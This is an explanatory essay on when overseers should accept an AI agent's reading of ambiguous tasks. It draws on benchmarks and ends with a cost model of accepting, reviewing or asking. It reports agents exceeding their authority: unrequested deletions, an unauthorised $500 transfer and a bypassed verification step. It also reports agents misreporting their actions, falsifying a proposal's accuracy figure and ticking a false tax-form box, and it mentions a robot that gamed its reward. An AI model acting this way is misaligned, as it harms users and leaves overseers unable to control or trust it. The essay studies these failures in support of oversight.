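# When human overseers should defer to an AI system's reading of ambiguous tasks

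## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model connected to software tools, that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching files, running code, sending messages or changing databases. People describe these tasks in ordinary language, which can often be read in more than one way. The agent picks one reading and proceeds. Whoever supervises the work must then judge whether it picked the right one, and may know less about the subject than the agent does. *Deference* means accepting the agent's reading because the agent produced it, without checking it. This can be sensible, as it is when a pharmacist is left to work out a doctor's abbreviations, but it can also go badly wrong.

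Suppose a company is moving its customer database to a new system, and a manager tells an agent to "clean up the old customer records before Friday's migration". The agent could archive inactive accounts, which takes them out of daily use but keeps them retrievable. It could also merge duplicate records or delete records for good. An employee who knows less about databases than the agent does must approve its plan. The manager is the *requester*, the person who gave the instruction and whose purpose it serves. The employee is the *overseer*, who judges the agent's work. A *reading* is the meaning that the agent or anyone else gives to the instruction.

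*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a case much like this one. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

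### Three questions inside a reading

Asking whether the agent read the instruction correctly runs together several things that need different evidence.

The *technical question* depends on knowledge of the domain, such as what people who migrate databases usually mean by "cleaning up", whether the company can restore a deleted record, and whether removing a customer will break the invoices that point to that customer. The agent is more likely than the employee to know these things.

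The *question of purpose* is what the requester wanted to achieve. The manager may want a faster migration, may be tired of complaints from customers who get every letter three times, or may be under a legal duty to erase data. Each aim favours a different plan. If the manager wanted the data erased, archiving it would not be enough, even though archiving seems the safe choice. Osborne Clarke's *New ICO guidance on deleting personal data*, a law firm's summary of older guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, stresses the "significant difference" between deleting information irretrievably and archiving it retrievably. The regulator was worried about organisations that tell people their data has been deleted when it has only been archived.

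The *question of permission* is whether someone with the authority to allow an action has allowed the agent to take it. The agent's login may make it able to wipe an entire table without giving it permission to do so. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its test environment, where an agent can delete files without having permission to delete them. The manager's own authority may also have limits, for instance if the finance department has to keep the records.

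Bhatia and Neuman (2026) draw a similar line in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*. They consider what happens after an agent proposes an action and before it takes effect, and they object that engineers use the word "verified" for two different checks. The first is whether the action stays within a budget and a list of permitted files, which has a yes-or-no answer that anyone can confirm afterwards. The second is whether the action does what the user wanted. They argue that this has no such answer and that a system can only estimate it, because intent has no formal definition, nobody can observe the user's state of mind, and the user's later feedback depends heavily on how things turned out.

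They are right about certainty, but some evidence about purpose is better than other evidence. The manager's answer on Wednesday to "will anyone need these accounts back?" is much better evidence than a month without complaints. They also assume that someone has written the rules down when they treat permission as a clear yes-or-no question. Zhang and colleagues observe that when someone grants authority in a sentence of plain English, its limits are open to interpretation too.

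### What a more capable agent can settle

Capability helps most with the technical question, because the agent knows more about the domain than the overseer does. An employee who has never seen a database schema has good reason to give weight to the agent's account of which tables depend on which.

Greater skill only partly helps an agent work out the purpose of a task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, studied 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in later messages, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. In their running example, a user whose checkout page keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through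 and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does what it was told will charge customers twice. An agent that reads the logs can serve the user's purpose better than one that only follows the instruction. Likewise, if half of the old customer records were marked "erasure requested", the agent could infer a good deal about what the manager wants. But roughly half of the later requirements in the study could not be inferred from the project, however skilled the agent was at searching.

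Current models also miss many unstated requirements that they could infer. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the project contains evidence for every unstated requirement, then tested models with either a complete specification or a partial instruction. The success rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction; OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. Since the evidence was always available, these are failures of inference, and better models may well make fewer of them.

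Better inference won't help when the requester has not yet formed a preference. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater, and each had at least one feature on which they could not state a preference until they were given examples or an explanation. The researchers then tested models on simulated shoppers with half-formed preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences. When it instead had five turns of conversation with a shopper whose preferences were still half-formed, the two together ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. Part of that drop comes from shoppers failing to recognise the right item when they saw it, which is a problem for overseers too. For example, a manager may ask an agent to merge two records without ever having considered that this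 means choosing which phone number to keep. The manager then has no preference about the phone number for the agent to infer.

Permission is different again, because somebody has to grant it, and an agent doesn't gain it by knowing more about databases. Zhang and colleagues open with a woman who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. She lost nothing she needed, but she had asked only for suggestions. In their benchmark of 286 tasks, agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software, that rate had no correlation with how often the agents finished the task, and extra reasoning barely changed it (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Finishing tasks and reasoning for longer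 are only rough stand-ins for expertise. The rate did vary between configurations, from 10.5% to 26.6%, so some agents plainly keep within limits better than others, but someone else still has to set those limits.

Knowing the purpose of a task also doesn't establish that the agent has permission to do it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of how agents obtain users' consent, describes a customer service agent that has to serve each customer's wishes without letting any one customer decide what it is allowed to do. Similarly, the manager may want the records permanently deleted even though company policy forbids it.

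People disagree about how much permission an instruction implies. Under the strict rule in Anthropic's approval system, the user's words establish what the agent may do, and anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise a mass deletion. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, also want an AI system to stay within its task, even when going beyond it would benefit the user, but they would let context and unspoken implication determine the task's limits, as people do with each other. Under their approach, the agent might merge obvious duplicates without asking. The strict rule would more often require it to check with the user first, which is irritating when the agent only wants to merge duplicates but welcome when it is about to delete something.

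### Ambiguous, vague and incomplete instructions

People call many kinds of unclear instructions ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves the word for expressions with several distinct meanings, such as "bat". A vague expression, such as "bald", has borderline cases. An under-specified expression has a clear meaning but leaves out a detail, as when a man says he is going to visit one of his sisters without saying which.

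The manager's sentence has all of these faults. "Clean up" could mean archive, merge or delete. "Old" is vague, since an account untouched for ten years is old but one untouched for eighteen months may or may not be. And the manager didn't say whether the records must be recoverable. A philosopher might call "clean up" general rather than ambiguous, because all the plans fit the single meaning "make tidy", just as "aunt" covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the two are easy to confuse. Someone who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked will be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant, but not at the butcher's. Either way, the overseer has a problem, so it makes sense to define an *ambiguous task* broadly, as one whose instruction supports two or more reasonable readings or omits something needed to carry it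 out.

The finer distinctions still affect what to do next. If a phrase has several meanings, the employee can ask the manager to choose between them. If a word is vague, there may be no correct cutoff to discover, so the manager has to choose one, such as three years since the last order. If a detail is missing, someone has to supply it, though the agent may be able to find it in a file. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, classifies a gap as benign when an agent can infer what is missing.

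*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast between ambiguous and missing information to a task's goal, its context (which files, which sources) and its constraints (which actions need approval, what the agent must preserve). A missing constraint is probably the hardest of these for an overseer to deal with, because nothing in the wording reveals it. If the manager never mentions that finance needs seven years of records, the instruction looks complete.

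The agent's plan may not reveal the problem either. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to hold back, includes five cases built on everyday verbs with more than one practical meaning, such as "finalize", which can mean save or send. The models acted without mentioning that there had been a choice. An employee who reads "Step 1: delete inactive accounts" could easily conclude that the manager had asked for deletion. What the action affects also matters. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of instructions for running software systems, distinguishes between uncertainty about the action, uncertainty about its exact target, and how far the consequences reach. Deleting the wrong accounts from a live database could do far more damage than deleting them from a test copy.

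### Overseers who wrote the instruction, and overseers who did not

If the manager approves the plan, the overseer and the requester are the same person. The manager may know no more about databases than the employee, but knows the aim, to the extent there is one, and can grant permission within the limits of a manager's authority. The employee has only the sentence and its office context. The employee and the agent are therefore both guessing at the purpose, though an employee who has worked with this manager for years may guess better than the agent.

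Even an overseer who wrote the instruction can approve a plan that defeats its purpose. In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a developer at a software company describes approving an agent's clean-up with "yeah go ahead", without thinking about what it covered. Worktrees are separate working copies of a project. The agent removed all of them, including half-finished features, using an option that switches off the usual refusal to delete unsaved changes. It then reassured the developer that the branches still existed, which was true but didn't help. The developer presumably knew which work was worth keeping, but knowing the purpose protects an overseer only if they also understand the plan well enough to compare the two.

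### Three options and two errors

The overseer can accept the agent's reading, ask the requester, or send the reading for *independent review*, meaning a check whose result does not depend on the agent's own answer, arguments or sources. A database administrator does this by reading the manager's instruction and inspecting the tables before seeing the agent's plan. Asking the agent whether it is sure does not count, because the result depends on the agent's own answer. An overseer can also accept a reading without deferring to the agent. For example, an employee who restores a few archived accounts to see whether it works has checked that part of the plan.

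The employee can learn different things from each option. The administrator can say whether a deletion is reversible, and perhaps whether it breaks a written policy, but has no special knowledge of what the manager wanted. The manager does, and can also give permission for anything within the manager's authority. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though some of that gap may exist because more careful agents ask more. The employee can reasonably use different options for different parts of the plan, such as accepting the agent's account of how the tables fit together but still asking the manager whether anyone will want the accounts back. All of this takes time and attention, so the right choice depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

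An overseer can accept a wrong reading or reject a right one, and guarding against one error tends to produce more of the other. The employee might approve permanent deletion when the manager wanted an archive, or block a correct merge, so that the duplicates move to the new system on Friday and cause trouble for years. Bhatia and Neuman add that the two errors are not equally visible. People notice a harmful action, but a system that keeps stopping to ask appears safe while its users learn to approve without looking. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the company also reports that people stop paying close attention. This fatigue adds to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output and give too little weight to evidence against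 it.

An overseer who rejects everything would look perfect if researchers counted only wrong approvals. They therefore measure *appropriate reliance*, which means both accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### Why the problem also arises in training

Developers train models partly on the judgements of human raters, who score or compare outputs. Training makes the kinds of output they rate highly more likely. Raters are overseers, but they often did not write the instruction. If a rater wrongly believes that "clean up" meant permanent deletion and scores the result highly, the model becomes more likely to read similar instructions the same way. The rater's mistake can therefore affect users outside the company, while the employee's mistake damages one database.

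Tallinn and Ngo describe an experiment in which a person rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball. The system learned to put its claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it, and it still got the reward. The reward depended on what the rater believed had happened, and the same is true when a system misreads an instruction. A rater who sees a tidy customer table may have no way of knowing that the missing accounts mattered. Tallinn and Ngo expect such judgements to get harder as systems become more capable, and they suggest that end users also supply evaluations, including reports of when a system misunderstood them. Those users would at least know what they meant. Researchers on *scalable oversight*, which is the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, test this difficulty directly with *sandwiching*. In sandwiching, non-experts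 oversee a model more capable than they are, and the result is checked by experts or against known answers.

Training can also reward the opposite error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why raters disagree, found that standard reward models, which learn to predict ratings, fail to capture the disagreement. It also found that language models used to judge other models' answers can unfairly mark down a system for asking what an under-specified prompt meant. An agent that asks the manager what "clean up" means may then score worse than one that guesses.

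## How AI agents settle unclear instructions, and how often they go wrong

An agent told to "clean up the old customer records" has to notice that the instruction is ambiguous before it can act sensibly. It can then look for clues, such as a retention policy in a shared folder or notes from the last migration. For whatever is still unclear, the agent can ask, make an assumption and state it, or make one without saying so. Real agents don't always follow this order, and some never notice the ambiguity.

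These choices give the overseer very different information. If the agent asks a question ("archive or delete?"), the employee learns that the instruction was unclear, ideally before any records have changed. If it states an assumption ("I took 'old' to mean no order for three years"), the employee can see where the reading could be wrong, though often only after the work is finished, and sometimes only deep inside a long report. If it proceeds silently, the employee gets a table that looks the same whether the agent weighed three readings or noticed only one. If it searches for clues, the search may appear in its log, but the employee will see it only by reading the log.

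### How often agents notice

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations, ask about missing details, make assumptions or stay silent. The team first collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers. The researchers rewrote 203 queries after seeing an answer, and in 176 of them they added information, usually the scope of the question (a period, a place, a population), the correct technical term, or a preference about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave them to three agents without hinting that anything was missing.

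The table gives the percentage of responses of each kind on two of the three question sets, with every applicable kind of detail removed.

| Agent | Question set | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
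| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

Some of this comes from the agents' design. DR Tulu doesn't support multi-turn conversations, so asking questions would serve little purpose. But it could still have stated its assumptions, and on ResearchQA it mostly didn't.

On ResearchQA, all three agents lost 60 to 65% of their score, which measured how well the report met the needs expressed in the original, complete question. The citations were about as good as before. One question asked about using an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the mention of surgery was removed, the answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score halved. A reviewer would naturally check the citations in a report like this, but that would not have revealed the problem.

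Stating an assumption did not make the answer better either. In three of the four conditions, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than responses that showed no awareness of a gap. It seems plausible, as Wen and colleagues suggest, that the unnoticed gaps were the mild ones, where a guess was likely to be right anyway.

Nobody assigned the agents to state or omit their assumptions, so the two groups of questions may well differ in difficulty. A stated assumption is still useful because the overseer can correct it.

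An agent can also infer the right meaning without help. When the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu wrote about sodium hydroxide and zeolites anyway and scored higher than it had on the full question. An overseer who sees several such successes will come to trust the agent's readings, but those successes are little evidence of whether it would notice a gap that mattered.

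### Which gaps do the damage

AM-Bench, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues that separates ambiguous from missing information, shows how the damage depends on what the requester left unclear. It contains 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task has one complete version and six with an unclear goal, context or constraint. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), three times per task version, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints separately.

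Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known all along, so the estimates are probably too high.

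| What was unclear | Finished (%) | Kept to constraints (%) | Did both (%) | Estimated gain from questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 6.6 |
| Goal, missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 6.6 |
| Context, missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 9.6 |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 3.1 |
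| Constraint, missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the goal is unclear, agents mostly leave the work unfinished, which an overseer can see. In some of those runs the agent stopped to ask, which may have been right. Missing constraints are a much worse problem, because agents without them finished slightly more often than they did with complete instructions, and every job they finished broke a rule.

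The zero result is a little unfair to the agents, since the benchmark holds them to rules that nobody told them about. But an overseer faces the same problem if the manager never mentioned finance's seven-year rule. Agents' questions barely help here because they are rarely about constraints, so the overseer has to bring the constraints up.

How often an agent asks also depends heavily on the harness. Agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with unclear instructions when using NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's by 8.1. So an overseer who has learned when a model tends to ask in one product can't assume it will do the same in another. Good work on clear instructions also doesn't predict good work on unclear ones. The two GPT models ranked highest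 with complete instructions, but fourth and fifth out of five, on average, without them.

### What a question is worth, and when

*LHAW* removed one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 variants. It tested five models from late 2025 on these variants, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user knew the missing details and answered only questions about them. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which makes the success rates higher than they would be for single attempts.

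On a set of tool-use tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could always solve with full instructions, its success rate fell to 47% when details were missing and recovered to 78% when it could ask a user who knew them. The agent's questions were part of the problem. A model acting as judge found flaws in many of them, most often that the agent had combined several questions into one.

Models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. However, the judge found that GPT-5.2 over-asked in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything, and on the other two benchmarks it gained less per question than most of the other models.

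Agents also ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. Over 300 tool-use attempts, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user sitting beside it, ready to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. The gain in partial-credit score fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. A company that tells its agent not to bother people is therefore accepting more guesses.

In AM-Bench, missing information did more harm than ambiguous information, which seems to conflict with an observation in *LHAW*. There, vague wording such as "the file" could be particularly risky because agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a deleted detail sometimes left a gap obvious enough to prompt a question. The two results are reasonably compatible. An agent that proceeds without asking does worse with missing information than with vague information, but agents are also more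 likely to notice when information is missing. AM-Bench estimates that asking questions would raise the success rate to 36.6% for a missing goal, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous one.

An answer also has to arrive while the agent can still use it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of the *LHAW* variants and supplied the missing detail themselves at set points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the expected number of steps. On the tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded 40% of the time. Agents told at the 10% mark succeeded 78% of the time, nearly as often as those that knew the goal from the start. Agents told at the 30% mark succeeded 50% of the time, and by the 70% mark the information no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, stayed useful longer. It helped a little up to about the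 halfway point, but agents told at the 90% mark did worse than agents that were never told.

This makes sense because the goal shapes every later step, while an agent can often find an input by looking around. But the evidence for exact cut-offs is weak. The steep drop for goals is based on 18 combinations of task and model. On the code-repair tasks, learning the goal at the 90% mark still raised success from 46% to 71%. On a set of simulated office tasks, even fully informed agents failed so often that timing made no visible difference. It is safe to conclude that agents should ask about the goal before starting, but not that asking after the halfway point is never worthwhile.

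When left to decide for themselves, agents asked clarifying questions late, if at all. In 300 sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An employee who gets the question "archive or delete?" at that stage may reasonably think that nothing has happened yet, so it would be wise to ask what the agent has already done.

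### Failing to hold back

Sometimes an agent should wait for clarification before acting on an unclear instruction. *AgentAbstain* tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a version with a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data that means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

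The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but only 59.1% of those that called for restraint, and models that were good at one were not necessarily good at the other. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored nearly the same as Gemini overall, was the only model that did better at restraint than at acting. Within the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models got better at acting but worse at restraint, though models newer than those tested may do better.

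Agents were no more careful when a task involved changes, such as deleting a file or sending an email. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agent had already received that reason in a tool's output but went ahead anyway.

In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent withheld the action without telling the overseer, who might then assume the job was done. In 19.7%, it went ahead with the action. In 2.6%, it acted and then reported that it had held back, which is the rarest failure but the worst for an overseer. Several models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An overseer who read only the final message would think the agent had been careful.

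### Training agents to ask useful questions

If models ask too rarely, or about the wrong things, developers can try to correct this through training. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question only for the difference it makes. Rewarding every question would produce an agent that pesters people. In the paper's example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive settles the choice, while asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose.

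During training, the system stops partway through a task and runs the rest several times from that point. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question and gets the answer. In the others it continues as usual, and may ask questions of its own. The average difference in final score between the two sets of runs estimates the question's value. A small separate model, the controller, learns to predict this difference, and the agent learns from the same runs to ask better questions and use the answers better. The process then repeats, because a question's value changes as the agent improves. For example, an agent that has become good at guessing arrival times no longer needs to ask about them. In use, the controller puts its highest-rated question to the user only if it predicts a gain.

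With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this approach had the best average score in all ten settings tested. It beat the strongest alternative by 13.2 percentage points on a travel-planning test and by 6.5 points at judging whether a request lacked information. The trained agent also did better than the original model with the controller switched off, so the training had changed the agent itself.

The method can score runs only if what the user wanted is known. That is easy with a simulated user and much harder with a manager who hasn't thought about phone numbers. The method also values a question only by its effect on the result of the task. If the agent would have guessed correctly that the manager wanted an archive, asking has no value by this measure, even though the employee who has to approve the plan might have welcomed the question.

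### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also write down how they want their models to handle unclear requests. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when it is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can delay long tasks considerably, the constitution suggests finding a way to pose the question while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

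The 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, gives similar guidance. When the user's intent is unclear, the model should usually offer a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. When acting as an agent, it should be more cautious and try to avoid irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

Both documents therefore allow an agent to guess about small things and call for more caution before large ones. The policy is sensible, but the test results suggest that models have followed it unevenly. *AgentAbstain* found almost no extra restraint before actions that change things, and the deep research agents mostly failed to state their assumptions. An overseer shouldn't assume that a particular agent followed the policy just because it is written down.

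The constitution also warns Claude against motivated reasoning towards conclusions that would let it finish some version of the task, and asks it to be especially careful before deciding that a boundary doesn't apply. For anyone thinking of deferring to an AI system, this is a more serious concern than ambiguity.

### Honest misreadings and convenient ones

An honest misreading happens when an agent picks the most likely meaning given the evidence and turns out to be wrong. A convenient reading is one the agent chooses because it lets the agent finish, score well or skip a difficult step. This needn't involve anything like a human motive, since training that rewards finished tasks could bias an agent towards readings under which the task counts as finished.

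Deference relies on an agent's misreadings being honest mistakes. An overseer can decide whether it is tolerable for an agent to misread one instruction in twenty at random, but errors that all favour declaring the job done will cluster in the hard cases, where the overseer most needs an accurate account.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *JUST DO IT!?*, collected examples on both sides of this line and several that are hard to place. They built 90 desktop tasks to reveal what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. Nine models showed it in 80.8% of tasks on average. The researchers kept tasks that reliably triggered the problem, and the models are well behind today's, so the individual cases are more useful than the average, which doesn't estimate everyday behaviour.

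In one, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a directory. There were two scripts, and one would delete every file. Agents often chose by name without opening either, which looks like an honest but careless mistake. In another, the instruction left both the amount and the account for a bank transfer unclear, and GPT-4.1 sent the entire $2,350 in the checking account. The agent seems to have gained nothing by choosing that amount over a smaller one, except that it could complete the transfer without asking.

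A user told GPT-5 to ensure that a research proposal would be accepted. The agent deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, when it could have improved the grammar and style instead. It had the true figure and replaced it, which is hard to explain as just an over-literal reading of "ensure". An overseer who saw only the finished proposal would find it very convincing.

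Sometimes the agent's written reasoning shows whether it misread the facts. When Claude Opus 4 filled in a tax form for an international student, it correctly noted that the student was not a US citizen, but ticked the box for citizens anyway because the user had asked to pay as little tax as possible.

Telling the agents to consider safety and context, and to reflect before each step, reduced the average rate from 80.8% to 61.4%. Claude Opus 4 improved most, from 63.3% to 21.1%. But on the tasks with ambiguous instructions, GPT-5 carried out its unwanted plan about as often as before (53.3% of tasks, compared with 50.0% earlier), so overseers can't count on such prompts to work.

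Agents also differ widely in how well they report what they did. The 17 models in *AgentAbstain* rarely acted and then claimed to have held back, but on tasks that involved changes, GPT-5.1 did so in 10.1% of the runs that called for restraint and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. Kimi K2.5 withheld the action without telling the user in 37.6% of its runs, about twice the average rate. These differences are so large that it makes little sense to ask how far people should trust AI agents in general.

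An agent can also mislead an overseer by leaving an obstacle out of its report. Suppose the customer database agent cannot open the file that lists which accounts are under legal hold, so it guesses which ones are. If it doesn't report this, the plan will look complete to the employee, who won't know to go and find the file.

An obstacle that an agent meets during a task can also be a rule it is meant to follow. In one of the simulated tasks in *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verification step by using a different tool. In another case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for a required check was missing, then made an unauthorised $500 transfer anyway. A restriction is often the clearest available evidence of what an agent is permitted to do, and an agent that treats it as a technical problem has decided for itself that it may proceed. The final result may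 not reveal this, but the log will often show a blocked action followed by a different route to the same end.

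## When accepting a reading costs less than asking or reviewing

An overseer can seldom be sure that an agent has read an instruction correctly, and checking takes time that may be worth more than the mistake. A short calculation shows when that is so. It uses six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent's reading is right
- *L*, the loss if someone acts on a wrong reading
- *r*, the cost of a review
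- *d*, the chance that the review catches a wrong reading
- *f*, the chance that the review rejects a right reading
- *k*, the cost of rejecting a right reading

If a reading is right with probability p and acting on a wrong one loses L, accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Reviewing it has an expected loss of r + (1 − p)(1 − d)L + pfk, where r is the effort each review takes, d is the chance that the review catches a wrong reading, f is the chance that it rejects a right one, and k is the loss from that rejection. Asking causes only a delay, as long as the requester can answer.

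Suppose the agent's reading of "clean up the old customer records" has a 90% chance of being right. A review by the database administrator costs $100. It catches 60% of wrong readings but also rejects 5% of right ones, and each of these false alarms costs $200. Interrupting the manager and waiting for an answer costs $300. If the agent archives the wrong accounts, staff can restore them for $500, but permanently deleting them costs the company $50,000. These invented figures give the following average costs.

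| Plan | Accept | Review, d = 0.6 | Review, d = 0.1 | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive (L = $500) | $50 | $129 | $154 | $300 |
| Delete (L = $50,000) | $5,000 | $2,109 | $4,609 | $300 |

The employee should accept the archive because a review would cost $109, counting false alarms, and prevent only $30 of expected loss. For the deletion, reviewing is much better than accepting, and asking is much better than either.

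If only L changes, accepting is cheapest up to a loss of about $1,800, reviewing is cheapest from there to about $4,800, and asking is cheapest above that. Because a review misses 40% of wrong readings, its expected cost grows with L, while the cost of asking stays the same. For reviewing to cost as little as asking in the deletion case, the administrator would have to catch about 96% of wrong readings.

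An administrator who catches only one wrong reading in ten saves the company very little, yet everyone will believe that somebody has checked. Even a competent administrator could perform this poorly, because they have no special knowledge of what the manager wanted. So d depends on the kind of mistake as well as on the reviewer, and experiments would have to measure how often real approvers catch mistakes.

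The calculation leaves out the cost of redoing the work after a review catches a wrong reading, so it understates the cost of refusal. By this calculation, refusing the deletion without a review would cost only $180 (90% of $200), but nobody would then know what to do with the records.

The $300 for asking is also a low estimate. *LHAW* lists three drawbacks of asking a question, which are the interruption, the delay while work stops, and the trust an agent loses by asking too often. It leaves weighing them against the value of the answer to future work. The manager may also answer wrongly. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, asking about the deletion costs $800, which is still much less than a review.

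### Reviews that cannot change the decision

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) measures the value of consulting a person by how much the overseer gains, on average, from changing the decision after hearing the answer. By this measure, even an informative review has no value if the original decision would remain the best one whatever the person said. The measure is a version of the value of information, an older idea in decision theory.

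In the archive example, an objection from the administrator raises the chance that the reading is wrong from 10% to 57%. Going ahead with the plan would then cost $286 on average and blocking it $86, so the employee should switch to blocking it, which saves $200. But because the administrator objects to only 10.5% of plans, the review saves an average of $21 per plan, less than the $100 it costs.

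For the deletion, there is no point in paying for a review of the manager's purpose before asking the manager, because the employee will end up asking whatever the review finds. If the administrator finds nothing wrong, the chance of a wrong reading falls from 10% to about 4.5%. The expected loss is then 4.5% of $50,000, which is still more than $2,200, so the employee should spend $300 on asking. If the administrator objects, somebody will have to ask the manager what to do instead. A technical review may still be worthwhile, because the manager can't say whether the deletion will break the invoices.

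Shah and colleagues tested the distinction on 500 chest X-rays, using an image classifier and five radiologists who looked for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When correctly finding a condition and correctly ruling one out were worth the same, radiologists tended to improve decisions where they improved predictions, with an average correlation of 0.48. The researchers then made correctly ruling out a condition worth five times as much as correctly finding it, so that the best policy was to act only when the probability exceeded five in six. Although the radiologists knew as much as before, their opinions now had no estimated effect on any decision in 18 of the 25 combinations. Among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion had no decision value in 97.4% on average.

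An overseer who sends reviewers the cases they are most likely to disagree about may therefore waste much of the reviewers' time. The method needs good probability estimates, though. In simulations with deliberately distorted estimates, it sometimes misclassified a quarter to a half of the worthless reviews as useful.

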